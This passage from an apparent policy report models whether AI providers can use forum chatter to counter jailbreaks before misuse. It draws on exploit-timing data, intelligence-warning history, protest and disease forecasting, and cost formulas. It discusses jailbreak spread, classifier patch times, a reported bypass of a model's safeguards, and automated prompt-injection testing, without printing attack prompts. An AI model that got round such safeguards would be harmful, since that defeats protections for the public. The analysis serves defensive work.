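| 32 to 365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| 2 to 4 years | 13.2% | 7.5% |
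| More than 4 years | 12.6% | 11.1% |

The median could have fallen from 120 to 80 days without attackers becoming faster. The number of published flaws rose by 45% in half a year, which by itself adds short lags to any count based on recent attacks. Garrity counted about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, in line with his figures for 2024 and 2025.

Attackers first used about 61% of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's 2026 data more than a month after publication. Rapid7 (2026), which sells security services, said in March that the "predictive lead time" between disclosure and exploitation had "largely disappeared". This may be true of the most serious flaws, which its figures cover, but it isn't true of exploited flaws in general.

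For the quarter of flaws that attackers use by the day of publication, a warning would have to come from earlier discussion, which Ladd found on criminal sites for only 5% of flaws. For the 61% at the other end of the distribution, publication is already a public warning, so forum posts are useful mainly for deciding which flaws to fix first, the task that Tavabi and colleagues set their model.

### Activity before disclosure

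Attackers' behaviour may give earlier warning than anything they write. GreyNoise runs sensors that record scans and attempted attacks across the internet. Its *Ten Days Before Zero* tracked activity aimed at 18 technology vendors' products over 103 days and identified 68 surges that came before the disclosure of 33 flaws, by a median of 11 days. GreyNoise saw eight surges between 39 and 2 days before Cisco disclosed a flaw with the highest possible severity rating.

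These surges in probing of Cisco's devices could reveal an attacker who never posts. But although they came before the flaws were disclosed, some may have been attacks already under way. GreyNoise counts only surges that preceded a disclosure, so we don't know how many weren't followed by one. Large vendors disclose flaws often, so some surges will precede a disclosure by chance, although GreyNoise, which sells this kind of data, says statistical tests confirmed the pattern.

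For AI misuse, the nearest equivalent is the trail of failed jailbreak attempts in a provider's own logs.

### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

The history of software flaws is a useful guide to AI misuse only where the two are alike.

| | Software flaw | Jailbreak for a commercial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Shared name | CVE number, though few forum posts quote it | None |
| Official publication date | Yes | None |
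| What a reader of the first post still needs | Often exploit code and a vulnerable target | Access to the chatbot |
| Who has to apply the fix | Everyone who runs the software | The provider |
| How long it stays useful | Sometimes more than four years | Recently a few days to a week |
| Who can see attempts | Each target, separately | The provider, where it keeps logs |

Even with a numbered list of jailbreaks, researchers would still have to decide which reworded prompts count as new. Everyone who exploits a software flaw uses the same mistake in the same program, but jailbreak users can change the wording, the fictional setting and the request itself until little of the original text is left. Matching fails fairly often even for formal descriptions of software flaws, so researchers should expect more errors with jailbreaks.

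Speed is a more important difference. People who first report a flaw often disclose only that it exists, so an attacker still has to write code and find somebody who hasn't installed the fix. According to Ladd, an exploit typically appears about a week after official publication. A jailbreak post usually contains the whole attack, and a reader can paste it into a chatbot within minutes. It is more like the release of Mirai's source code than the announcement of a flaw. The weeks and months in VulnCheck's figures are therefore a poor guide to how long a provider has before the first reader tries a new jailbreak.

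On the other hand, a provider can fix its own model for every customer at once, while a software maker has to wait for its customers to install an update. Many of the late attacks in VulnCheck's data presumably succeed because the victim never installed one. Open-weight models are more like old software, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak for such a model may keep working for years.

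An AI provider should compare any forecast based on forum posts with one based only on its own past misuse, because Deb and colleagues found that the simpler forecast of cyberattacks usually did better. The provider could use better data than they had, since its logs may record failed attempts as well as successful ones. The results for individual software flaws suggest that posts may be more useful for choosing which jailbreaks to test first than for predicting when misuse will rise.

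Jailbreak posts are also more specific about their target than most talk about cyberattacks. They usually name the model the jailbreak works on, because other users need to know, so an analyst can tell which provider to warn. By contrast, Sarkar and colleagues were trying to predict attacks on a particular company but found nothing on the darknet forums that referred to it, so they had to rely on general patterns of activity.

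## Intelligence research on warning

Governments tried to predict attacks from scattered clues long before anyone forecast cyberattacks from forum posts. Much of the research on how they do this goes back to Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor in 1941. This research mostly concerns a few large attacks, whereas AI companies mostly face many small abuses. But in both cases, someone has to decide how much to trust an early clue when most earlier ones were false alarms.

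### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, argued in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that American agencies already had many of the signals they needed to anticipate the Japanese attack. They lost some in noise, meaning reports that pointed to other dangers, such as a Japanese advance to the south or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed other signals, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who could have used them. The signals were easy to pick out afterwards because everyone knew where Japan had attacked. Analysts who look for an earlier forum post after a fraud have the same benefit of hindsight.

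If Wohlstetter is right, collecting more reports may not help, since it adds noise as well as signals. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, thought the greater danger was "a poverty of expectations", meaning that people watch for familiar threats instead of likely ones.

A lack of communication can also be a signal. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modelled an analyst who must choose between warning now and waiting to learn more. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor carried considerable information, which the Americans misinterpreted.

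Some invented numbers show how this can work. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a fleet has sailed to attack. A fleet on its way to attack would keep radio silence 90% of the time, and any other fleet 30% of the time. If the analyst hears nothing, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.3} \approx 0.14$$

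An attack is still unlikely, but the risk has nearly tripled. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Cynthia Grabo thought that even an estimated 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led the Navy to disperse its ships. An analyst who only counts messages would have taken the silence as a sign that an attack was less likely.

### How analysts build a warning

Grabo was a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for 30 years. In the early 1970s she wrote a classified textbook, and a shorter public version, *Anticipating Surprise*, came out in 2002. *Anticipating Surprise* distinguishes an indicator, a step that an enemy might take before attacking, from an indication, which is evidence that the enemy is taking it. American agencies began listing indicators in about 1948. They based the lists on what any army must do before a war, and on the particular country's military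 doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises.

Grabo did not expect too much of these lists. A country preparing for war may take only a small fraction of the listed steps, and its opponents will see even fewer. She wrote that merely ticking off items had never produced a warning.

Agencies also tried sorting indicators by how long before an attack they should appear, but largely gave this up. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had moved to the border on 7–8 May, more than three months earlier. In 1956, the Soviet Union made all its preparations to crush the Hungarian revolt in a few days. An average of these two lead times would have been a poor guide to the next invasion.

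Grabo preferred a chronology of every fact, rumour and oddity that might matter, arranged by the date it happened rather than the date someone reported it. Events that had seemed unrelated could then turn out to have begun at the same time.

She also warned against settling a judgement by majority, because in past crises a minority had often been right. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people study the crises that surprised them, and in those the majority was wrong almost by definition. With enough analysts, someone will nearly always have made the correct forecast.

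A correct forecast helps only if someone acts on it. American forces detected Chinese troops in Korea in late October 1950, and on 15 November an interagency committee gave what Grabo considered substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention. Nobody ordered the advance towards the Chinese border to stop, and the Chinese launched their main offensive 11 days after the warning, on 26 November.

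Grabo calls a warning strategic if it comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures. It may come months ahead and give no date. Tactical warning comes when an attack has begun or is too close for the attacker to call off. In online abuse, offenders' hopes in 2023 for interactive video resemble strategic warning, while a post containing a working jailbreak resembles tactical warning.

Strategic warning can make tactical warning possible. Without it, Grabo argues, agencies may not look for signs of an imminent attack, or may dismiss the signs they see. She believed the United States could have avoided the disaster at Pearl Harbor by using all its available reconnaissance to search for the Japanese ships. But strategic warning doesn't guarantee tactical warning. In 1944 the Germans were fully prepared for an Allied invasion of France, yet Allied deception helped surprise them in Normandy.

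### False alarms and prevented attacks

In the first months of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on western Europe, often at the last minute. The Dutch received several warnings, some of them from a senior German intelligence officer. Grabo considers these warnings valid when given, but each looked false once the date had passed. When the attack came on 10 May 1940, neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces.

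The political scientist Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, describes a similar case in Israel. The command thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. David Elazar, the chief of staff, had been wrong in May and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Both cases suggest that an unfulfilled warning weakens the response to the next one, though neither shows by how much.

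A forecaster can avoid false alarms by never giving a warning. Betts repeats a story about a British official who worked at the Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Colleagues predicted war to him every year, and he always told them they were wrong. He boasted that he had been mistaken only twice. Those two mistakes were the world wars, but if he made one forecast a year, he was still right about 96% of the time.

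A good warning can also look like a false alarm. If it leads defenders to prepare and the attacker then gives up, the predicted attack never happens. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's remark that successes "may be indistinguishable from failures". A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly cites an old saying among intelligence officers that every event is either an operational success or an intelligence failure, so they get blamed for disasters but get no credit for preventing them.

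This paradox distorts any measure of precision. Suppose an analyst issues 50 warnings, 10 of which would come true if nobody acted. Defenders act on all of them and prevent six of the 10 attacks. Only four warnings come true, so the measured precision is 8%, when it would have been 20% without the defence. A manager who saw only the 8% might stop paying for warnings that had prevented most of the attacks.

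In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) argues that warnings shouldn't be divided into successes and failures, because many fall in between. In the Korean case, for example, the committee's forecast was right but the commanders ignored it.

### Are failures inevitable?

Betts argues that no reform of intelligence agencies can put an end to surprises. Evidence is ambiguous, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. The usual remedies, such as appointing someone to argue the opposite case, either are impractical or cause new mistakes while correcting old ones.

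Two failures a year apart illustrate his point. Before the October 1973 war, officials disregarded signs of an attack because those signs contradicted the finished assessments. In the 1974 Cyprus crisis, things went wrong partly because decision-makers paid attention to the latest raw reports instead of the finished analysis. A rule against either mistake would have made the other more likely.

Changes in organisation can have the same problem. After the 1973 war, some people proposed giving Israel a central evaluation unit and more independent civilian intelligence. Betts points out that the United States already had equivalents and had misjudged the same war. In his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, he recalls that overseers wanted to restrict the circulation of secrets after learning that the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was a Soviet spy. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) noted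 in its review that the main recommendation after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was instead to share more information.

A warning also has to pass through several stages. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* uses a four-part chain devised by the strategist Thomas Mahnken: an enemy's first action, collection, analysis, and the people who decide. If each part worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chain would work only 41% of the time.

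Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), is more hopeful. He compares successful attacks with ones that defenders stopped, and concludes that prevention requires precise tactical warning and decision-makers who are willing to listen. According to a review from Air University Press, he argues that the Americans lacked the tactical intelligence they needed before Pearl Harbor and responded poorly to what they had. He rejects the common view that they had enough intelligence and merely misunderstood it.

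Dahl contrasts Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* explains that by then Navy codebreakers could read some Japanese naval messages and had concluded that the next target was Midway. Commanders who had just been through Pearl Harbor were probably also more willing to believe a warning. Both of Dahl's conditions had improved, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

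His work on terrorism offers more cases. A Belfer Center policy brief explains that foiled plots are worth studying because hindsight can reveal missed opportunities before an attack such as 9/11, but not whether taking them would have prevented it. Dahl later worked with Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson on a larger comparison of plots. Its jihadist cases, described in *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, include 121 plots in the US and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017. The researchers count a plot as foiled only if somebody intervened. A plot that ended because the bomb didn't work or the plotter had second thoughts counts as failed and shows nothing about warning.

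Foiled plots are hard to count. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, acknowledges that organisations that study terrorism prosecutions think the US government has exaggerated how many plots it has stopped. A list of plots, like any other set of known incidents, also can't show how often specific information turned out to be wrong.

Dahl therefore answers only part of Betts's argument. He gives good reason to think that agencies can stop more attacks, but Betts can accept this, since intelligence failures can be inevitable even if most plots fail. Agencies can't obtain precise intelligence just by deciding they want it, and a leader who responds to every specific warning will also respond to the false ones. Elazar took the danger seriously in May 1973 and lost influence in October as a result.

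Grabo also denies that failures are inevitable. She points out that significant indications nearly always preceded the failures that mattered. Wohlstetter would agree about the indications, but they are much easier to recognise once the attack has happened. Grabo is more persuasive when she says that an imperfect warning can still be useful.

### EMBERS

Surprise attacks are too rare to test forecasting methods well, but protests are common enough. The EMBERS system forecast civil unrest in ten Latin American countries from tweets, news, blogs, Facebook pages, food prices and other public data. IARPA funded it through a programme that began before CAUSE, the agency's cyberattack programme. From November 2012, EMBERS issued about 40 forecasts a day, each with a date, a city, the group that would protest, the reason and a probability. MITRE, an independent research organisation, compiled a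 list of real protests from newspapers and scored the forecasts against it.

Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, explain the scoring. A forecast could match a protest in the same country if the predicted and actual dates were no more than seven days apart and the forecast came before the first newspaper report. A stricter version also required the two locations to be within 300 km of each other. Each pair received up to one point for each of date, location, type of event and group. The date score was

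$$DS = 1 - \frac{\min(|\text{actual date} - \text{predicted date}|,\ 7)}{7}$$

so a forecast that was two days out earned 0.71. The scorers then paired forecasts with protests, one to one, in the way that gave the best total score. Precision was the share of forecasts with a partner, and recall was the share of protests with one.

The lead time of an EMBERS forecast ran from the forecast to the newspaper report, not to the protest itself. If people protested on Monday, EMBERS issued its forecast on Tuesday and a newspaper reported the protest on Wednesday, the forecast had a lead of one day. Newspapers usually report protests quickly, so this probably added little to the average lead time. The same rule would greatly overstate lead times in a study of AI misuse, where months can pass between an event and the first public report.

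In their results for one month, Ramakrishnan and colleagues report an average lead time of 8.88 days, a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.82. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) gives results for three points in the programme, shown here with IARPA's targets in brackets.

| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead (days) | 3.89 (1) | 7.54 (3) | 9.76 (7) |
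| Precision | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.94 (0.65) | 0.87 (0.80) |
| Recall | 0.80 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.79 (0.80) |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.1 (3.25) | 3.4 (3.5) |

The precision figures are less impressive than they look because the ten countries had hundreds of protests a month, so even a vague forecast could easily match one. But EMBERS beat a simple model that projected the previous three months forward, scoring about 0.4 quality points higher under the looser rule and 1.0 higher under the stricter one.

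Some of the lead time came from the system's design. EMBERS combined five models, one of which used no posts. That model looked for patterns in the past three months of protests and issued its forecasts two weeks ahead. In the month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues analysed, this model's forecasts had an average quality of 3.0, compared with 2.76 for the model that searched news and social media for announced protests. Similarly, in Deb and colleagues' cyberattack forecasts, past attacks were often a better guide than forum posts.

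Forecasts generally become less accurate as the lead time grows, because fewer clues exist that early and people have more time to change their plans, as Hitler did in 1940. The quality of EMBERS forecasts fell at first as the lead time increased, but rose again at the longest lead times because organisers had announced some protests on Facebook well in advance. Forecasts with long lead times therefore lose little accuracy when the people involved publish their plans and keep to them.

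EMBERS had more trouble with protests that nobody had planned far ahead. In June 2013 it forecast the growth of Brazil's protests over bus fares but missed their start. Muthiah and colleagues explain that public anger may build for a long time and that it is hard to tell which event will set it off.

They also tested what each kind of source contributed. Using only news, blogs and other non-social sources made the average lead 30% longer than using everything, but reduced recall by 33%. Using only social media reduced the lead by 55% and recall by 14%. Social media thus helped EMBERS find more protests, and the non-social sources gave it more advance notice.

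These results probably overstate how well a similar system could warn of AI misuse, because protest organisers have to publish a time and place to attract participants, while someone with a jailbreak can use it without announcing anything.

### Many small abuses

Betts's argument is strongest for rare, enormous events. A country may face one such attack in a generation, so its analysts get little practice and its leaders can't learn from experience how often the warnings are right. When abuses are frequent, an organisation can score its warnings every month, as MITRE did for EMBERS, and drop the sources that keep producing false alarms. It can also sometimes test whether its defences work by comparing warnings it acted on with similar ones it didn't, which would help with the paradox of successful warning.

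Misses are also easier to accept. A CIA review of *Enemies of Intelligence* reports that Betts wants policymakers to accept an occasional disaster. That is hard advice for a government worried about nuclear war, but reasonable for a company that misses one of a hundred scams. On the other hand, a low-probability warning is harder to justify acting on when the possible harm is small. Suppose a precaution would prevent harm $H$ if the warning is true, and costs $C$ whether or not it is. On average it is worth taking if the probability $p$ that the warning is true satisfies

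$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

A 10% chance was enough to justify moving a fleet, but it would not justify a filter that blocks thousands of innocent customers to stop a few spam messages.

Dahl's advice seems easier to apply to small abuses. In a later report on the US Department of Homeland Security, Dahl found that traditional law enforcement had stopped the vast majority of the unsuccessful attacks he examined. This suggests that acting on many specific leads can work without a broad theory of the enemy. A post that contains a working jailbreak is a very specific lead.

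Terrorists often need weeks to recruit people and obtain weapons, which gives the police time to act on a tip. Jailbreak users need no such preparation, so even a precise warning to a receptive company may come too late to stop the first uses.

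## Whether a warning arrives in time to be used

Whether a warning comes in time depends on both how early the post appeared and how fast the provider acts, so the calculation has to include both.

A provider meets a technique in time only if people discussed it beforehand somewhere the monitor collects from, the analysts recognised the post as a warning, and the lead was longer than the detection delay and the response time together. For techniques that people go on to misuse, the chance of this is

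$$P(\text{in time}) = c \times r \times P(L > D + R)$$

where $c$ is coverage, $r$ is the share of relevant posts that analysts recognise, $L$ is the lead time, $D$ is the detection delay and $R$ is the response time. Coverage has already removed the techniques that people misused first, so $L$ here is always positive.

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI misuse, so the example has to be invented. Suppose coverage is one third, as in the earlier example of 60 misused techniques, and analysts recognise half of the relevant posts. Leads follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The median is 10 days and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 1.5, so about two thirds of the leads fall between 2 and 45 days. The share of leads longer than $t$ days is

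$$P(L > t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(10/t)}{1.5}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the company needs 7 days from post to defence, about 59% of the leads are long enough. Multiplying 1/3 by 1/2 by 0.59 gives about 10%. The company therefore meets one misused technique in ten, even though the typical lead is longer than the time it needs.

| Time from post to defence | Posts recognised | Leads long enough | Techniques met in time |
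|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Half | 59% | 10% |
| 2 days | Half | 86% | 14% |
| 7 days | All | 59% | 20% |
| 30 days | Half | 23% | 4% |

Even an instant response would raise the total only to 17%, because the analysts would still miss half of the posts and two thirds of the techniques would still not appear on the forums. With these numbers, better recognition would help more than any increase in speed.

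The multiplication is a simplification. Analysts have more chances to notice a technique that people discuss for months, so the posts they recognise probably have longer leads than average. But they will also notice some of those posts late, which uses up part of the extra time.

### Why an average is not enough

The mean lead in this example is 31 days, three times the median, because a few leads last many months. A 30-day process would be too slow for 77% of the leads, though a manager who heard that forums give a month's warning on average might think it was adequate.

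The median can mislead too. If the median stayed at 10 days but the standard deviation of the leads' logarithms were 0.5, a 7-day process would be fast enough for 76% of the leads and a 30-day process for about 1%. To choose between the two processes, the company needs to know how much the leads vary.

The spread also determines how much it helps to respond a day sooner. Cutting the response time from 7 days to 6 makes another 4% of the leads usable, while cutting it from 30 to 29 adds less than 1%.

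Response times also vary, and this variation can help. Suppose the company deals with half of the posts in 1 day and the other half in 13. Its average response time is still 7 days, but 68% of the leads are long enough, compared with 59% when every post takes 7 days. A company that makes the easy fixes quickly can therefore do better than one that handles every post the same way.

### How long real defences take

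The most detailed figures on response times come from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Adjusting the classifiers for a new jailbreak "can often be done in 1-10 days", while an entirely new kind of defence takes weeks to months. In a test, creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying one can take days.

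The same test gives some idea of how well a quick fix works. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system and split them by date. It used language models to write variations on the attacks in the first half, then trained the new classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, those attackers had never faced the new classifier, so they could not adapt to it.

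The figure of 1 to 10 days may also be optimistic. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the jailbreaks it had learned of privately, from outside testers and by offering rewards for reports, "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", but it did not say how many days they took.

OpenAI has reported a faster fix for a different kind of problem. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a session. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company fixed them within one business day. These were partly ordinary software flaws, which programmers can often correct without retraining a model. During separate work on biological misuse, OpenAI met its British testers about once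 a week and received more than a dozen detailed reports, but it doesn't say how long each fix took. The security company Aurascape says that it reported another ChatGPT flaw on 4 August 2025 and that OpenAI patched it within two weeks.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the most precisely dated case. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model would return on 1 July, 19 days after the controls, with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Repairing the model took much longer than switching it off, though Anthropic spent part of that time reviewing the evidence with the government.

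Retraining the model itself is slower still. Piet and colleagues note that because of the expense, a deployed model's safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. Developers can retrain a separate classifier every week. In the paper's partly simulated record of 2023, weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks that the classifier missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. With weekly retraining, it can still take up to seven days for the classifier to learn a new jailbreak.

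No company seems to have published how long it usually takes to ban an account. Automated systems can ban an account immediately, as they did with two of the North Korean accounts in Anthropic's August 2025 report, but an investigation may take much longer. A ban also leaves the technique available to everyone else.

The next table applies these times to the invented example. Most of them start when the company learns of the problem, so the calculation adds one day for an analyst to notice the post. The table uses 60 days where a source gives only "weeks to months" and 90 days where it gives only "months".

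| Defence | Response time | Leads long enough | Techniques met in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for a flaw in ChatGPT Agent | 1 day | 86% | 14% |
| Adjusted classifier | 1 to 10 days | 86% to 47% | 14% to 8% |
| Patch for Aurascape's flaw | Up to 14 days | At least 39% | At least 7% |
| New classifier for Fable 5 | 19 days | 32% | 5% |
| New kind of defence | 60 days (assumed) | 11% | 2% |
| Retrained model | 90 days (assumed) | 7% | 1% |

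The difference between the two ends of the range for adjusted classifiers is bigger than it looks, because at 10 days a company would also be trying to block some short-lived jailbreaks that had already stopped working.

### Misuse that takes months to do harm

So far "in time" has meant before the misuse, but for some dangers a later deadline makes more sense. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that allows itself one month to respond to a new risk. A month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, but a beginner might need months, which would leave time to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation of a jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards, the estimated risk took three months to cross the developer's limit.

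Anthropic makes a similar assumption about weapons. It expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so losing access partway through could end the project. If the harm always came at least 60 days after the first misuse, and a block always stopped it, the 30-day process would be in time for every technique the analysts recognised. Its success rate would then rise from 4% to 17%.

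Somebody might get a complete plan from an AI model in one session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic says it can't confidently say how likely this is. Scam messages and fake sexual images can cause harm within minutes of being generated.

### The cost of chasing every post

A faster process makes each true warning more useful, but analysts also have to pursue the warnings that come to nothing. Let $C$ be the cost of pursuing one warning, $H$ the harm avoided when a defence is ready in time, and $s$ the share of true warnings that leave enough time. Pursuing every warning pays if precision is higher than

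$$p^{*} = \frac{C}{sH}$$

This is the break-even precision. The simpler rule for acting on intelligence warnings, $C/H$, assumed that the precaution would always be ready in time.

Suppose pursuing a post costs $1,000 and stopping a technique in time avoids $50,000 of harm. For a company with a 7-day process, 59% of true warnings are early enough, so it breaks even if 3.4% of the posts it pursues are true warnings. With a 30-day process, it needs 8.6%. If each post cost $5,000 to pursue, the company with the 7-day process would need 17%, and a monitor that was right one time in ten would lose money.

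$H$ should include only the harm that the company would not have prevented anyway. If the company would have found a jailbreak in its own logs the next day, the forum post prevents one day of misuse, which may be worth very little. But the formula leaves out the benefit of a late defence, which can still stop many later uses.

Rewards for reporting jailbreaks give a rough idea of what a warning is worth. In February 2026 Anthropic was paying up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests in a subject, so it presumably valued such a report at least that highly. Forum monitoring that cost $1,000 per post would be equally good value if one post in 45 revealed an equally serious jailbreak. But since May 2025 the company had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak of its strictest safeguards, and the contractors who search darknet sites for it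 had found none in private spaces either. Anthropic could not tell whether none existed there or the contractors had failed to get into the right places. The jailbreaks it did learn of came from the reward programme and from outside testers.

### What a false alarm does to ordinary users

$C$ also includes the harm that a defence does to innocent customers, which can easily exceed the analysts' wages. When Anthropic retrained its classifier on new jailbreaks, the share of questions it blocked in one set of difficult but harmless science questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, or 36 more per 1,000. The error rate would be far lower in ordinary conversations, but a large provider handles so many that the total could still be large.

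The new classifier for Fable 5 also flagged more harmless programming requests. The model's biology safeguards had been too broad since its release and often passed ordinary health questions to a weaker model. On 7 August, two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a correction that cut these transfers by about 85% in the company's tests. A defence built in a few days can therefore inconvenience people for much longer.

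Suspending the whole model was the most disruptive response. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including some of its competitors', could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability, yet everyone who used Fable 5 lost access to it for 19 days.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) while the model was still offline. The paper noted that the severity was contested. It recommended that the government assess each jailbreak first and base the response on the result, from a patch up to cutting off public access.

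Checking a warning before acting on it limits most of these problems. An analyst can try a posted jailbreak in an hour, and users are affected only if it works and the company blocks it. Sorting material by risk before people review it also helps. After Anthropic discovered that contractors had been using its models without the filters for biological weapons, it had Claude search their conversations for harmful content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read only 92 transcripts, the 62 and a random 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

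False alarms also do harm that is hard to measure, since people who have followed up too many of them may ignore the next warning.

### Waiting for more evidence

An analyst can avoid many false alarms by waiting to see whether a technique spreads, but waiting leaves less time to act on the warning. Researchers who design systems to detect disease outbreaks face the same trade-off and plot it as an activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve. *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* describes the curve as a plot of the expected time to detection against the false-positive rate. Each point on the curve is one setting of the alarm threshold. A low threshold gives early alarms but many false ones, and raising it gives fewer, later alarms. If one system's curve lies below another's throughout, the first system detects outbreaks sooner at every false-positive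 rate.

To draw the curve, researchers need outbreaks whose starting dates they know. *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics* describes how to simulate them. The researchers added a simulated epidemic to real medical records and ran the detector for 80 days on the records with and without it. They counted alarms in the unaltered records as false and those that appeared only in the altered records as true. They then moved the epidemic to another week and repeated the test. A company could run a similar test by planting invented posts in a copy of a forum archive.

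Researchers can usually calculate the delay on the vertical axis only for outbreaks that the system detects, so a system that catches a few obvious ones quickly looks excellent. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* deals with this by counting each missed outbreak as a delay of 28 days. Suppose one system detects 3 of 10 outbreaks after 2 days each, and another detects 9 of 10 after 5 days each. The first seems faster, but when misses count as 28 days, its average delay is about 20 days and the second system's is about 7.

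Comparisons of speed also have to hold the false alarm rate equal. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* set each method's threshold to give a false alarm about once every six months, and then about once every three years, before comparing their speed. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* also plotted the delay against the number of cases a year, which is closer to what a small team of analysts needs to know.

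A provider can't decide from the curve alone, because it doesn't show the effect of a day's delay. The invented lead times can show that effect. Suppose forum users post 100 possible techniques in a month, people later misuse 10 of them, and the provider needs 7 days to respond once an analyst raises the alarm.

| When the analyst raises the alarm | Alarms | Later misused | Post to defence | Techniques met in time |
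|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first post | 100 | 10 | 7 days | 5.9 |
| When a second user says it works | 29 | 9 | 10 days | 4.5 |
| When it has spread to several sites | 11 | 6 | 17 days | 2.2 |

Waiting for a second user raises precision from 10% to 31% but delays the response by three days. Pursuing every technique from the first post produces 71 more alarms and stops only 1.4 more techniques. At $1,000 an alarm, each additional technique stopped costs about $49,000, which is barely worthwhile if stopping it avoids $50,000 of harm. The company should wait for a second user if the threat is minor spam, but act on the first post if the technique might kill people.

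### When some leads are hours and others are months

A single bell curve may not fit these lead times. Readers can paste a posted jailbreak into a chatbot within minutes, whereas the offenders who hoped for interactive video in 2023 were writing a year or more before it became common. Suppose half of the lead times have a median of 12 hours and half have a median of 200 days, each with a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithms. The overall median is still 10 days, although hardly any lead times are close to that.

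| Time from post to defence | Long enough in the original example | Long enough with two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Nearly 100% | 96% |
| 2 days | 86% | 54% |
| 7 days | 59% | 50% |
| 30 days | 23% | 49% |

In the original example, cutting the process from 30 days to 2 almost quadruples the share of leads that are long enough. If the leads fall into two groups, one short and one long, the same cut adds only about 5 percentage points, because the long leads were already long enough and most of the short ones are still too short. A company that knew only the median might spend a lot on this improvement for almost no benefit.

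If a technique is discussed only hours before it is used, the defence has to be running before the post appears. Anthropic can automatically add instructions to a conversation when a classifier suspects that the user wants spam or malware, and this works on any wording the classifier catches. Providers can also look for weaknesses themselves, without any warning from a forum. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attacks on the company's own browser agent, meant to find weaknesses so that they can be fixed before outsiders exploit them. Blocking a single posted prompt is less useful when the lead is this short, because a skilled attacker may soon have another. According to CNAS, British government testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

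A week or two of warning is enough to adjust a classifier, while months leave time to retrain the model, build a new kind of defence, require proof of identity, or change a product before its release. X could have used the eight months after the first press report on Grok's images of undressed people for this kind of work. Posts that give this much notice seldom describe a method that a quick filter could block.

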